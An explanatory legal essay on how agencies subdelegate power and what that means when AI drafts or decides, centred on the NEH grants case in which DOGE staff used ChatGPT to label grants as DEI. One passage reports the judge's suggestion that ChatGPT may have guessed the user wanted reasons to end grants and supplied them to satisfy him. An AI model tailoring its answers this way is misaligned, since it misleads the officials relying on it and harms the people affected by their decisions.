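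Feinstein and Nou, in *Submerged Independent Agencies*, measured who receives subdelegated power. They found 5,549 subdelegations in the Federal Register from June 1979 to August 2019. They classified 1,400 by hand and used those to build and test a classifier that separated grants of real discretion, such as the power to issue rules or impose penalties, from minor tasks such as authenticating documents. That left 3,358 grants of real discretion. Political appointees made 99 percent of these grants, and 59 percent went to civil servants, whom appointees can't easily fire. Once appointees had given power to civil servants, they or their successors rarely took it back. At the Food and Drug Administration, career employees issued almost all of the 1,889 rules published between 2001 and 2018.

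*Strategic Subdelegation*, a second paper by Feinstein and Nou, used campaign donations to estimate the politics of appointees and civil servants. Appointees gave more power to civil servants who shared their views, especially in the last months before the other party took over the White House. Both papers cover only published subdelegations. The EPA has kept many in staff manuals on an internal server, other agencies have recorded them in meeting minutes, and some are probably no more than a spoken request to "make a decision." It can therefore be hard for an outsider to find out who at an agency was entitled to decide something.

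Published subdelegations can bind the superior who made them. Under the *Accardi* principle, named for a 1954 deportation case, an agency must follow its own rules. If a rule gives a bureau chief the final say, a court may set aside the secretary's decision to overrule him unless she amends the rule first. The same principle could apply to an agency that uses AI. If its rules assign a choice to a particular official and software makes the choice instead, the agency has broken its own rules, even if the statute would have allowed it.

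Two days before leaving office in January 2021, President Trump ordered that only senior appointees could sign regulations. President Biden revoked the order about a month later. Such a rule ensures that a senior person's name is on the document, but it would do little to stop that person from signing whatever the software produced.

### Is an AI system a subordinate, an outsider or a tool?

These cases are all about people and organizations, so what they mean for an LLM is a matter of inference.

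The presumption in favor of subdelegation does not cover AI systems, because the D.C. Circuit presumed only that power may pass to a subordinate federal officer or agency, and software is neither. Agencies would gain most from calling the system a subordinate, since a secretary could then give Gemini the final say over a class of decisions. Agency staff can restrict what a model sees, rewrite its instructions and switch it off, which is more control than the FCC has over its nonprofit. This control makes the model look like a subordinate, but a superior can also question, reassign or discipline a subordinate who decides badly, and that is much of the reason it is safe to say the agency remains responsible. The Constitution is another obstacle, because anyone who exercises significant federal authority on a continuing basis has to be an officer, and nobody can appoint a computer program to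 an office.

The outsider category fits better in some respects. A company such as Google trains the model, so policy drift is a realistic worry. SweetREX, for example, had to rely largely on that training when it weighed a regulation's costs against its benefits. If the model is an outsider, an agency can't let it make decisions, but can use it to gather facts, such as which regulations cite a repealed statute, and to give advice, which would include writing drafts.

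But it would be odd to say that Google had decided which housing regulations to repeal, because Google knows nothing about them. And if the government trained its own model and ran it on its own computers, no outsider would be involved, though officials could rely on the model just as uncritically.

Courts will probably find it easiest to call the system a tool. In the litigation over canceled humanities grants, a federal court treated ChatGPT as the government's own instrument. On this view the decision belongs to whoever used the software, so an official can't blame the software for it. A court then has to find out whether that person had the power to decide. This can matter more than anything about the model. DOGE wrote the SweetREX prompt, but the power over housing regulations belongs to the housing secretary. If DOGE's staff had in effect made the choices, the department would have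 the same problem as the Attorney General who lets someone outside the Justice Department decide. (The answer might change if the department had hired those people itself.)

The word "tool" fits a spreadsheet better than an LLM, though. A spreadsheet applies a formula that somebody chose, but an LLM asked whether a regulation places an undue burden on small businesses applies a standard that nobody at the agency has spelled out. Kagan drew a similar line between arithmetic and policymaking when she described the FCC's nonprofit. It is probably most sensible to treat the system as a tool when asking who is responsible, and as an outside adviser when asking how much an official may leave to it.

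### Approving a draft unread

Agencies can reply that drafting is never delegation, because a draft has no legal effect until an official signs it, and whoever signs it has made the decision. This is right for most AI drafting. If a secretary decides to cap a fee at $50 and a model writes forty pages explaining the cap, the cap is her decision even if she only skims the explanation.

Suppose she asks for a rule on storing hazardous chemicals and says nothing more. The model produces a complete draft with quantity limits, deadlines and exemptions. After the public has commented, she signs the final version without opening it, and nobody else has checked more than the spelling. The limits are now law, though no human chose them. This seems to differ from the rubber stamp that Williams ruled out only in that the outsider is a machine.

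Officials have always signed things they haven't read, and since the *Morgan* cases of the 1930s and 1940s courts have rarely let anyone question an official about it. The law can tolerate an unread signature on staff work because in most cases the secretary could have given the decision to the staff member who wrote the rule. If she signs it unread, critics can say at worst that a subordinate made a decision she was allowed to give him, perhaps without the right paperwork. That fallback doesn't exist if a model wrote the rule, because she could not have given the decision to the model.

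The secretary therefore doesn't always have to read the draft herself, but someone who could lawfully hold the power must have made the choices in it. If a career engineer worked through the chemical limits and changed those he disagreed with, her unread signature is no worse than usual. The President can rely on fewer people in this way, because section 301 limits who can receive his power. If he signs an order unread and a White House lawyer without Senate confirmation settled what was in it, section 301 would not have let him delegate the decision to that lawyer.

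Any of this would be hard to prove in court. Under Kagan's reasoning, a record of approving every draft would not be enough, since good drafts would probably produce the same record. A challenger would need evidence of how the official approved the drafts.

### An example: recalling a medical device

In 1990 Congress instructed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to order a recall on finding that a medical device "would cause serious adverse health consequences." According to Feinstein and Nou, the secretary delegated this power to the FDA commissioner in a published rule, and in 2001 the commissioner delegated it to sixteen career officials, the directors and deputy directors of various FDA offices and centers. Each delegation went to a subordinate, so the presumption covers both, and a center director can order a recall under her own signature.

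Suppose one of these centers starts using an LLM to read thousands of injury reports and group the ones that seem to describe the same fault. This is fact-gathering, which the center could hire a contractor to do. Later the model also recommends recalls and drafts the orders. The director reads the most important reports, agrees and signs. The model's recommendations are advice, and the arrangement stays lawful even if she agrees every time.

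As reports pile up, the director tells her staff to send out an order in her name whenever the model rates a device as dangerous. The statute still requires a finding about the device, but now only the model makes one. A manufacturer would compare this with *U.S. Telecom*, where the FCC had handed the states "almost the entire determination" of whether a statutory requirement was met. It could add that state officials could at least explain their reasons.

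The government might reply that the director set the threshold herself, which makes the model a shortcut like the private exams in *Tabor*. This argument would be fairly good if the threshold were definite, such as five reports of the same battery failure, because she would have decided what counts as dangerous and the model would only count the reports. It would be weak if the rating combined dozens of considerations that she had never specified.

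The government might also quote Kagan on approvals, but that would not work for a standing instruction, because the director never approves any particular order. If the director clicked "approve" on each order without reading it, the government could point to her approval, and the outcome would depend on whether the court followed the 2004 or the 2025 reasoning. The 2004 reasoning seems to fit better, because the manufacturer would be arguing that the FDA had not made the finding Congress required of it, not that a private body was governing.

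The statute's wording could matter too. If Congress had told the secretary to have devices recalled "in accordance with standards" that she prescribes, the government could cite *Batterton* to argue that she only had to write the standards.

If the manufacturer won, the court would probably set the recall aside, and the director could then read the file and issue a new order. Redoing one recall this way would be a small inconvenience, but redoing hundreds would be a lot of work for an agency.

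The case would be different again if a junior analyst ran the model, picked the devices and sent out the orders under the director's name. The commissioner could have given the analyst the power to order recalls, but never did. The government would have to argue that having the director's name on the orders was enough to make the decisions hers.

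## The humanities grants case: letters signed by one official and decided by others

In April 2025, something like the analyst example happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Two DOGE employees used ChatGPT while choosing which grants to end, then sent termination letters under the name of the agency's acting chairman. They ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass termination since Congress created the agency in 1965. Three scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies, filed one lawsuit, the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients filed another, and the court combined them. On May 7, 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial because she thought the evidence left no real dispute about the facts.

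### How the agency awards and ends grants

The 1965 act gives the power to make grants to the NEH's chairperson, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chairperson and 26 private citizens whom the President chooses for their knowledge of the field, reviews applications and advises the chairperson. The chairperson must hear from the council before approving or rejecting an application, except for some small grants or when the council takes too long, but does not have to follow its advice. In practice, expert panels and staff assess each application first, and chairs have followed the council more than 90 percent of the time.

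The act has much less on what happens after an award. If a recipient substantially fails to carry out a grant's purpose, the chairperson may count that against later applications, forbid the recipient to use the agency's name on the project, or require a disclaimer in whatever the recipient publishes. Adam Wolfson, who has since become acting chairman, testified that he could recall only "a couple" of terminations in roughly two decades at the NEH, and that those involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

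A general federal regulation on grants goes further, letting an agency end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities," but only "to the extent authorized by law." The government relied on this regulation in court.

### From a prompt to a spreadsheet

On his first day in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to stop funding "gender ideology," as far as the law allowed. In February he told agency heads to review their grants within 30 days, in consultation with DOGE. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with these subjects.

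Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders on March 12, 2025. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "gay," "equality" and "melting pot," and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants." The two men started with the staff's spreadsheet and read its short description of each project, but not the applications or anything NEH reviewers had written about them.

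Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "N/A." He pasted each description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He also told ChatGPT to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

Almost anything about people or culture can "relate at all" to DEI, so ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, and for a plan to digitize old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

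McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them to satisfy him. FedScoop's sources made the same point about SweetREX. This is plausible, but ChatGPT sometimes answered no, for example about a program in which veterans in West Texas would discuss books about war. The breadth of the question probably explains more of its answers.

Fox copied the answers word for word into his spreadsheets, which had one column for whether a grant was DEI and another headed "DEI Rationale." A sentence ChatGPT wrote from a summary became the recorded reason for ending a grant. Fox merged these results with the staff's ratings and gave the list to Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, without telling him where the rationales had come from. McDonald later testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for this. When lawyers showed him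 some of the rationales, he agreed that several made no sense.

Most of the same grants would probably have ended even if Fox had never used ChatGPT, though with different explanations. DOGE marked 1,057 grants as DEI, but its lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel, so around 400 ended without the DEI label. The lists had only about 40 Biden-era grants to keep, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with some $322 million left to recover.

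### The letters

On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to hurry McDonald. On April 1, McDonald told Fox that DOGE should let a project continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

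Fox drafted the letters and sent them from an account outside the NEH's email system. The plaintiffs described the account as an unofficial Microsoft address, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case's filings, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Each letter ended with the typed signature "/s/ Michael McDonald." McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name but had not typed it himself. On April 3, Fox told him that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organizations had gone out that night.

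The letters left out the reasons given in the spreadsheet. In the version that McMahon reproduced, DOGE told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda, and that the recipients had materially failed to comply with the terms of their grants, although nobody had checked whether any of them had failed to comply. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and the grantees got the details of the prompt only after the judge ordered the government to produce more documents.

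There is no sign that ChatGPT wrote any of the letters. The case was level 5 on the scale of AI involvement used earlier, in which software helps choose the action and a person does the drafting. Some NEH officials did not regard the result as theirs. The agency's director of research programs wrote to grantees that DOGE had terminated their fellowships and that "this was not an agency decision."

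### DOGE's lack of authority

McMahon held that the terminations were ultra vires because DOGE had decided on them and no statute gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. The government argued that McDonald had decided and DOGE had advised him, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider." McMahon considered his name on the letters "simply a fig leaf." She rejected his account because he had written the opposite at the time and could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and canceled others.

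The plaintiffs brought this claim outside the APA, so they had to show that no statute barred review, that they had no other adequate way to get it, and that DOGE had plainly exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that such claims are strictly limited, because they could become an easy way around the usual rules for suing an agency. McMahon thought this case qualified because DOGE had acted without any grant of power, rather than misreading one.

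Trump's executive orders did not give DOGE the power either. Under the orders, DOGE teams were to advise agency heads, and the Solicitor General had assured the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory." The judge added that even an order claiming to give DOGE the power would have failed, because a President cannot reassign by order a power that Congress has given to a particular official. For this she relied on the Supreme Court's decision against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, not on *U.S. Telecom*. The problem is still much the same as in *U.S. Telecom*, because in both cases someone other than the decision-maker Congress had chosen made the decision.

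The government's best argument on appeal is probably McDonald's testimony. He is the official Congress put in charge, and he swore that he had made the decision. A judge who rules without a trial normally can't resolve real conflicts in the evidence. McMahon relied on an exception for testimony that the rest of the record thoroughly contradicts. The emails make that reasonable, but an appeals court could disagree.

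### Free speech and equal protection

The First Amendment lets the government choose its own message, and Congress can decide what kinds of work to pay for. But when a program supports private speakers, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike the speakers' views. McMahon found that NEH grants support private speech. Recipients own the copyright in their work, for example, and the agency has them state that their opinions are not necessarily its own. She held that DOGE had unconstitutionally ended grants because it associated them with a viewpoint, DEI. She also held that ending grants because the Biden administration had awarded them unconstitutionally penalized perceived political association.

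The government cited *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed limits on abortion counseling in federally funded family planning programs. The judge answered that Congress itself had restricted that money, but had put no such limit on humanities grants and had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others.

The plaintiffs would have won on free speech even if all of ChatGPT's labels had been accurate, because that holding depended on why DOGE ended a grant. The Boston Pops project therefore had as good a claim as one that really was about diversity.

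The equal protection holding depended more on what ChatGPT wrote. The government needs a very strong justification to classify by race, religion or national origin, and a somewhat weaker one to classify by sex. McMahon found explicit classifications in Fox's search terms and in hundreds of ChatGPT's rationales. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. Fox testified that it counted as DEI because "it's focused on a singular race." He also said he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

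The judge's clearest comparison was between two projects for veterans. ChatGPT answered no for the West Texas reading program because it "focuses on veterans," and yes for a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans. The government argued that the terminations promoted merit and reduced waste, but the judge found no evidence that anyone had assessed merit or waste. She concluded that the terminations would fail even the most lenient constitutional test.

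The equal protection holding looks more open to challenge than the one on free speech. Equal protection cases are usually about how the government treats people of a particular race, but here race was mostly the subject of the projects. DOGE would presumably have ended the Colfax grant regardless of the filmmaker's race.

### The claim of arbitrary action

The plaintiffs also argued under the APA that it was arbitrary to end grants en masse without considering each one. McMahon did not decide this claim.

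She left it open because of a dispute over which court should hear such cases. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to order officials to reverse a decision. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that at least some APA challenges to canceled grants belong there. The Authors Guild conceded that these orders appeared to rule out its APA claim. The judge concluded she could still hear the constitutional and ultra vires claims, since they did not depend on any promise in the grant agreements. Those claims gave the plaintiffs everything the APA claim could have, so she chose to wait for a full Supreme Court decision.

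There is no ruling on whether a sentence from a chatbot can satisfy an agency's duty to give reasons. McMahon criticized the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of the rationales, which is a fair indication of what she would have said on the question. But she wrote that while describing the facts, so it is not a holding on the APA.

### The government's "chosen instrument"

In its free speech defense, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. According to its brief, Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight relevant context in the grant descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale." Fox called the answers an "intermediary step." The government was arguing both that the software, not the government, made the classification and that the classification didn't settle anything because people made the decision afterward.

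McMahon rejected the first argument. She compared it to the excuse of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who said that the devil had made her do it. She also noted that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI cannot escape punishment by blaming the software. She reasoned that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the test that each grant had to pass. ChatGPT was therefore "the Government's chosen instrument," and she saw no distinction between it and the government.

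The second argument failed for lack of evidence. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that he had let continue after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. In his deposition, Fox defended the classifications lawyers asked him about.

Later in the opinion, McMahon stated more broadly that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes." This reason differs slightly from the first. An agency that wrote the prompt is responsible because it set the software to work, while an agency that acts on results from a system somebody else configured, such as a vendor's screening product, is responsible because it used them. DOGE wrote the prompt and used the results, so McMahon didn't have to consider whether either would be enough alone, though her broader statement seems to require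 only that the government use the results.

Better evidence of human review would not have saved the terminations. Even if Fox had read every rationale carefully and rejected a third of them, he would still have ended the remaining grants because they related to DEI, and the judge held that ending grants for that reason was unconstitutional. Review could have helped only if the reviewer had replaced the question in the prompt with a lawful one.

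### If the chairman had used the same tool

The holding on authority has nothing to do with AI. Fox and Cavanaugh would have had no power to end the grants even if they had read every application and written a thoughtful page on each. For the other two holdings, ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence, because its use left a written record of the question DOGE was asking about each project. Staff making the same judgments without it would have left less of a record.

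If McDonald had typed in the same prompt himself, accepted the answers and signed the letters, he would still have lost on free speech, and on equal protection if that holding is right, because both concern the grounds for a decision rather than who made it.

The plaintiffs' claim about authority would have been harder to win if McDonald had made the decisions himself. McMahon would probably still have ruled against him, because she wrote that the 1965 act doesn't authorize wholesale cancellations on new ideological grounds. But she formally decided only that DOGE lacked the power, and she acknowledged that the act's rules on consulting the council are about awarding grants, not ending them. The Supreme Court has also warned against presenting ordinary disputes about a statute as ultra vires claims, and a chairman stretching his powers is closer to an ordinary dispute than an outsider acting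 without any.

The limits on an agency head's use of the "agency priorities" clause to end existing grants are still in dispute. Rowe (2026), in *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states*, reports on a July ruling against applying that clause retroactively.

The outcome would change more if the prompt had asked a different question. Suppose McDonald had asked ChatGPT which recipients had failed to file their required reports, and had ended those grants without checking the answers. The test would be neutral, and the regulation allows an agency to end a grant when the recipient breaks its terms. If ChatGPT wrongly listed a historian who had filed everything on time, none of the three holdings would help her. The agency could hardly blame the software, if other judges follow McMahon on that point, but the historian would still need either the claim of arbitrary action that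 the judge left open or a contract claim for her money in the Court of Federal Claims. Unchecked mistakes like this are likely to be common as agencies use more AI, and the ruling offers little help with them.

### Remedy and appeal

McMahon declared the terminations void, ordered the government to rescind the letters, and barred it from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. Because she certified the case as a class action, the ruling also protects the recipients who did not sue. She did not order the government to pay anyone, and the NEH can still end an individual grant for a lawful reason.

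She also refused to punish the government for losing messages that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had sent on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

On July 6, 2026, the government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked the judge to hold back 15 percent of the grant money in case they became entitled to fees from it. In August she held back 2.5 percent and postponed the decision on fees until the appeals are over.

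The Second Circuit may never rule on the use of ChatGPT. If it decides that the whole dispute belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, it would have to throw out the ruling without deciding whether McMahon was right about AI. It could also uphold the result solely on the ground that DOGE had no authority. One trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, so for now lawyers can cite the "chosen instrument" passage only as persuasive authority.

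## What a signature proves

Michael McDonald did not type his name at the bottom of the humanities letters, but that alone would not have made them invalid. American law lets one person write a document and another put the official's name on it, as long as the official has decided to issue it. McMahon did not rely on the signature because she concluded that McDonald had not made the decision to issue the letters.

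An official who signs somebody else's text adopts it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) collects the old cases on this point. In one, from Kentucky in 1814, David Cochran had written out a man's will and signed the man's name to it while the two were alone. The court still upheld the will because the man had told the witnesses that it was his.

Directives work in much the same way. Once an agency head signs a staff draft, people who object to it can sue her, and she has to defend it, amend it or withdraw it. (She seldom pays anything herself, because a suit to block an order is really against her office.) The same is true if a model wrote the draft. Her signature may matter even more then, since a model can't lose its job over a bad order the way a staff lawyer can.

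### Deciding to sign and affixing the signature

Under the Constitution, a President who approves a bill "shall sign it." In 2005 President George W. Bush's counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether the President could do this by telling a subordinate to use an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature. OLC answered that he could, as long as he had personally approved the bill and decided to sign it. He could not delegate that decision, but someone else could do the mechanical task of putting his name on the page at his direction.

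OLC based this on centuries-old rules about contracts, deeds and wills, and on earlier advice to sick or busy officials. In 1824 the treasury secretary was too ill to write, and Attorney General William Wirt advised that he could use a stamp. Wirt thought that adopting a signature someone else has written "makes it a man's own." But he assumed that the secretary could still see what he was stamping, so nobody could slip him the wrong paper.

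Government lawyers later stopped requiring the official to be present, but they wanted some assurance that the act was his. In 1917 the acting attorney general approved an engraved signature on farm loan bonds if it was the commissioner's "own conscious and deliberate act" and if the commissioner had satisfied himself that the certificate above it was true. In 1954 OLC saw no reason why a machine could not put the President's signature on the commissions of U.S. marshals. As a precaution, it suggested that he first sign a memorandum for the files naming each marshal.

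Bills were the hardest case, because presidents had always signed them by hand and OLC itself had suggested that they must. At least twice, the government had flown a bill abroad for the President to sign, once to China and once to Turkey. OLC attributed the custom to slow communications, since for most of American history a President could not know exactly what a bill contained until the paper reached him. Now he can get the text by fax or email. OLC evidently assumed that the President would know what he was approving, though it never required him to read the bill. In 2011 President Obama had a bill signed by autopen while he was abroad. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* discussed the plan at the time.

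### The autopen dispute

In 2025 Republicans began to argue that President Biden's aides had used the autopen to make decisions for him. That March the Oversight Project, a conservative investigative group, found autopen signatures on 32 of Biden's 51 clemency warrants, according to Racket News' *Timeline*. The group also argued that the 2005 opinion was wrong. The same month, Trump declared on social media that the pardons were void.

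On June 4, in the memorandum *Reviewing Certain Presidential Actions*, Trump ordered his counsel to find out who had directed the use of Biden's signature. "The Nation is governed through Presidential signatures," he wrote. He argued that if advisers had secretly used the autopen to hide Biden's incapacity, they had unconstitutionally exercised the President's power. He could be right about that even if the 2005 opinion is also right, because OLC never allowed aides to make the decision for the President.

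The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published its report on October 28, 2025, after interviewing 14 former Biden aides. According to the committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), the majority found that aides had concealed Biden's decline, exercised his authority and failed to document his decisions. It considered an autopen action void without "contemporaneous, written approval traceable to the president's own consent," according to The Federalist's *Oversight Committee Urges DOJ to Probe and Void Pardons* (2025). One of the majority's examples was an email sent on behalf of Jeffrey Zients, Biden's last chief of staff, which approved the use of the autopen for a list of pardons but did not show that Biden had approved it.

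Other records were also thin. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the National Archives found no notes clearly showing that Biden had attended any of four White House meetings on clemency. The staff secretary, whose office controlled the autopen, had emailed Biden's lawyers asking for proof that he had agreed to the pardons. Republicans saw this email as a sign of a cover-up, but it also suggests that she knew she needed his consent.

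Missing records are weak evidence that Biden didn't decide. Brown and Cappelletti (2025) noted in *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report, but offer little new information* that the report contained no concrete example of aides enacting a policy without his knowledge. The committee did not subpoena Biden, according to CBS 58's *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’*. He told the New York Times that he had "made every single one" of the clemency decisions. The House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied by quoting Zients's testimony that the pardon decisions followed "many, many meetings" and noting that the committee's chairman, James Comer, had himself issued official documents with a digital signature. They also quoted Trump on his own proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law of 1798: "I don't know when it was signed,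 because I didn't sign it." The White House said he had meant the 1798 act and had signed the proclamation.

The majority's demand for written approval goes beyond existing law. The common-law rules that OLC relied on usually allowed a person to authorize a signature orally, and a pardon may not need a document at all. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a prisoner's claim that Trump had commuted his sentence during a phone call. The evidence showed at most that Trump meant to act later, but the judges agreed that a President can grant clemency without writing anything down. Written approval would still be a sensible office rule. Theodore Wold, who worked in the first Trump administration, took roughly this position at a Senate hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Written Questions for Theodore Wold* (2025), he expected that a White House following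 normal practice would have kept cover memos or briefing books showing the President's approval.

Comer's second objection matters more for AI. Biden had commuted the sentences of roughly 1,500 people at once, and Comer complained that "the president himself has to know who he's pardoning." Biden told the Times that for large groups he had approved the standards but had not gone through every name. If Comer were right, no official could set criteria and leave software to apply them. But presidents have long granted clemency by category. Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam-era draft evaders that way in 1977, and Trump did the same for more than 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol.

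On November 28, 2025, Trump announced that he was terminating everything Biden had signed by autopen, which he put at 92 percent of Biden's documents. He wrote that nobody may use the machine "if approval is not specifically given by the President" (Koch, 2025, *Trump to void all documents allegedly signed by Biden via autopen*). That is very close to OLC's rule, so his dispute with Biden was about whether Biden had approved the documents. Four days later he declared them void, expressly including contracts, pardons and commutations. Legal experts expected litigation (Lucas, 2025, *What’s Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?*).

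The declaration probably changed little. Trump could already revoke Biden's executive orders for any reason. A bill normally becomes law after ten days without a signature unless Congress has adjourned, so voiding the signature on a statute would seldom matter. Pardons are different. No President has a recognized power to cancel a predecessor's completed pardon, so a court would have to find that Biden never granted the pardon.

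Nobody seems to have persuaded a court that Biden's autopen pardons are invalid. In March 2026, CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* reported that federal prosecutors in Washington had dropped a criminal investigation because they could not find a legal basis for pursuing it. The U.S. Attorney, Jeanine Pirro, responded that the department "cannot comment on ongoing investigations," which FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) interpreted as a sign that the investigation was still open. In June, *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?* (Green, 2026), an opinion column arguing that the pardons were invalid, acknowledged that no court had ruled and nobody had gone back to prison.

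The two sides disagreed about who had made the decision, and neither relied on who had drafted the warrants. Courts sometimes look behind a signature to find out who decided. The Supreme Court did so in two wiretap cases decided on the same day in 1974, *Giordano* and its companion, *United States v. Chavez*. In both cases the paperwork named an assistant attorney general who had not approved the wiretap. In *Giordano*, an aide with no power to approve it had done so, and the Court threw out the evidence. In *Chavez*, the Attorney General himself had approved it, and the Court allowed the evidence even though the papers named the wrong man.

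### The Morgan cases

How much an official must know before deciding is a separate question. The main authority is a series of Supreme Court cases from 1936 to 1941 about what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The secretary of agriculture had set maximum rates after a hearing that produced about 10,000 pages of testimony. The agents alleged that he had not heard or read any of the evidence and had relied on what his employees told him.

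In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the secretary of agriculture's order would be invalid if he had issued it without considering the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. An examiner could take the testimony, and competent subordinates could sift and analyze it, but the person who made the decision had to consider the evidence that justified it.

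The agents then tried to show that Secretary Henry Wallace had not done so. Wallace said he had "dipped into" the record from time to time to get its drift, read the agents' briefs and talked to his staff. In 1938 the Court struck down the order on other grounds, because the agents had never had a fair chance to learn what the government proposed and answer it. After Wallace issued a new order, their lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court ruled that "the Secretary should never have been subjected to this examination." Justice Felix Frankfurter compared him to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a judgment.

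The 1941 decision left the 1936 rule in place. An official who has to decide on the evidence must still consider it, but people who suspect she didn't can rarely question her about it. The 1936 rule is also narrower than it sounds, because the statute in that case required a "full hearing," and most directives are issued without one.

A later case shows how little review a court may expect from the official who signs. In 1973 a new FDA commissioner signed long and technical vitamin regulations less than two weeks after taking office. Opponents wanted to question him, since he could hardly have studied all the objections in that time. The Second Circuit refused to allow this in *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974). Judge Henry Friendly thought it would be enough if the commissioner had considered the summary of objections and answers in the preambles and discussed them with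 his staff.

That was a reasonable shortcut when staff had read the objections and written the summary. DOGE meant SweetREX to do most of that work, so an official who relied on the preamble would be relying on the model's account of the objections. Talking to staff would help her only to the extent that they had read the objections themselves. Hughes allowed "competent subordinates" to sift the evidence, and no court has yet decided whether a model can take their place.

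### The presumption of regularity

Judges also assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't, a rule called the presumption of regularity. The Supreme Court applied it against the government itself in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The Harding administration had sued to undo the Wilson administration's cheap sale of seized German chemical patents, arguing in part that the official who authorized the sale had not known the important facts. The Court presumed that he had. Although the case was about patents, it would be an awkward precedent for an administration trying to disown Biden's pardons.

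The Court described an exception for bad faith in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a Memphis park. If an agency gave its findings when it acted, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can question officials about their thinking. A judge can more readily ask officials to explain themselves when the agency gave no findings.

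Even strong evidence of bad faith may not be enough to make the signatory testify. When Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, a trial judge ordered him to testify about his reasons, but the Supreme Court blocked the order in 2018. The next year the Court agreed that the evidence of bad faith, which came from emails and other officials, justified looking beyond the official record, and it found Ross's stated reason contrived. The humanities grantees' lawyers were able to question McDonald and both DOGE employees under oath, but much of the damaging evidence in that case also came from emails.

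The presumption makes most sense when agencies work in the usual way, with specialists writing, lawyers checking and superiors asking questions. A judge who knows that a department wants Gemini to produce complete draft rules in 20 minutes has less reason to assume that those steps were followed. But a general plan is unlikely to count as clear evidence about any one order, because staff may have prepared that order carefully.

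### Signing an AI draft unread

Suppose the head of a federal pipeline safety agency asks for an emergency order on corroded pipes. A staff lawyer has a model draft it, checks the citations and puts the twelve-page order in the agency head's signature folder. The lawyer has missed a paragraph the model added, which requires operators to replace certain valves within 30 days. The agency head signs everything in the folder between two meetings.

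The order is hers, including the paragraph on valves, and inspectors will enforce it unless she withdraws it or a court blocks it. Her signature fully meets the standard of the autopen dispute, because she held the pen, knew which order she was signing, and meant to issue it.

It is much less clear that anybody decided on the valves. People are generally bound by private contracts they sign unread, because they are free to risk their own interests. But the official was using a power that Congress had given her for the public's benefit, so an operator could argue, as with the unread rule on hazardous chemicals, that she had left the decision to software.

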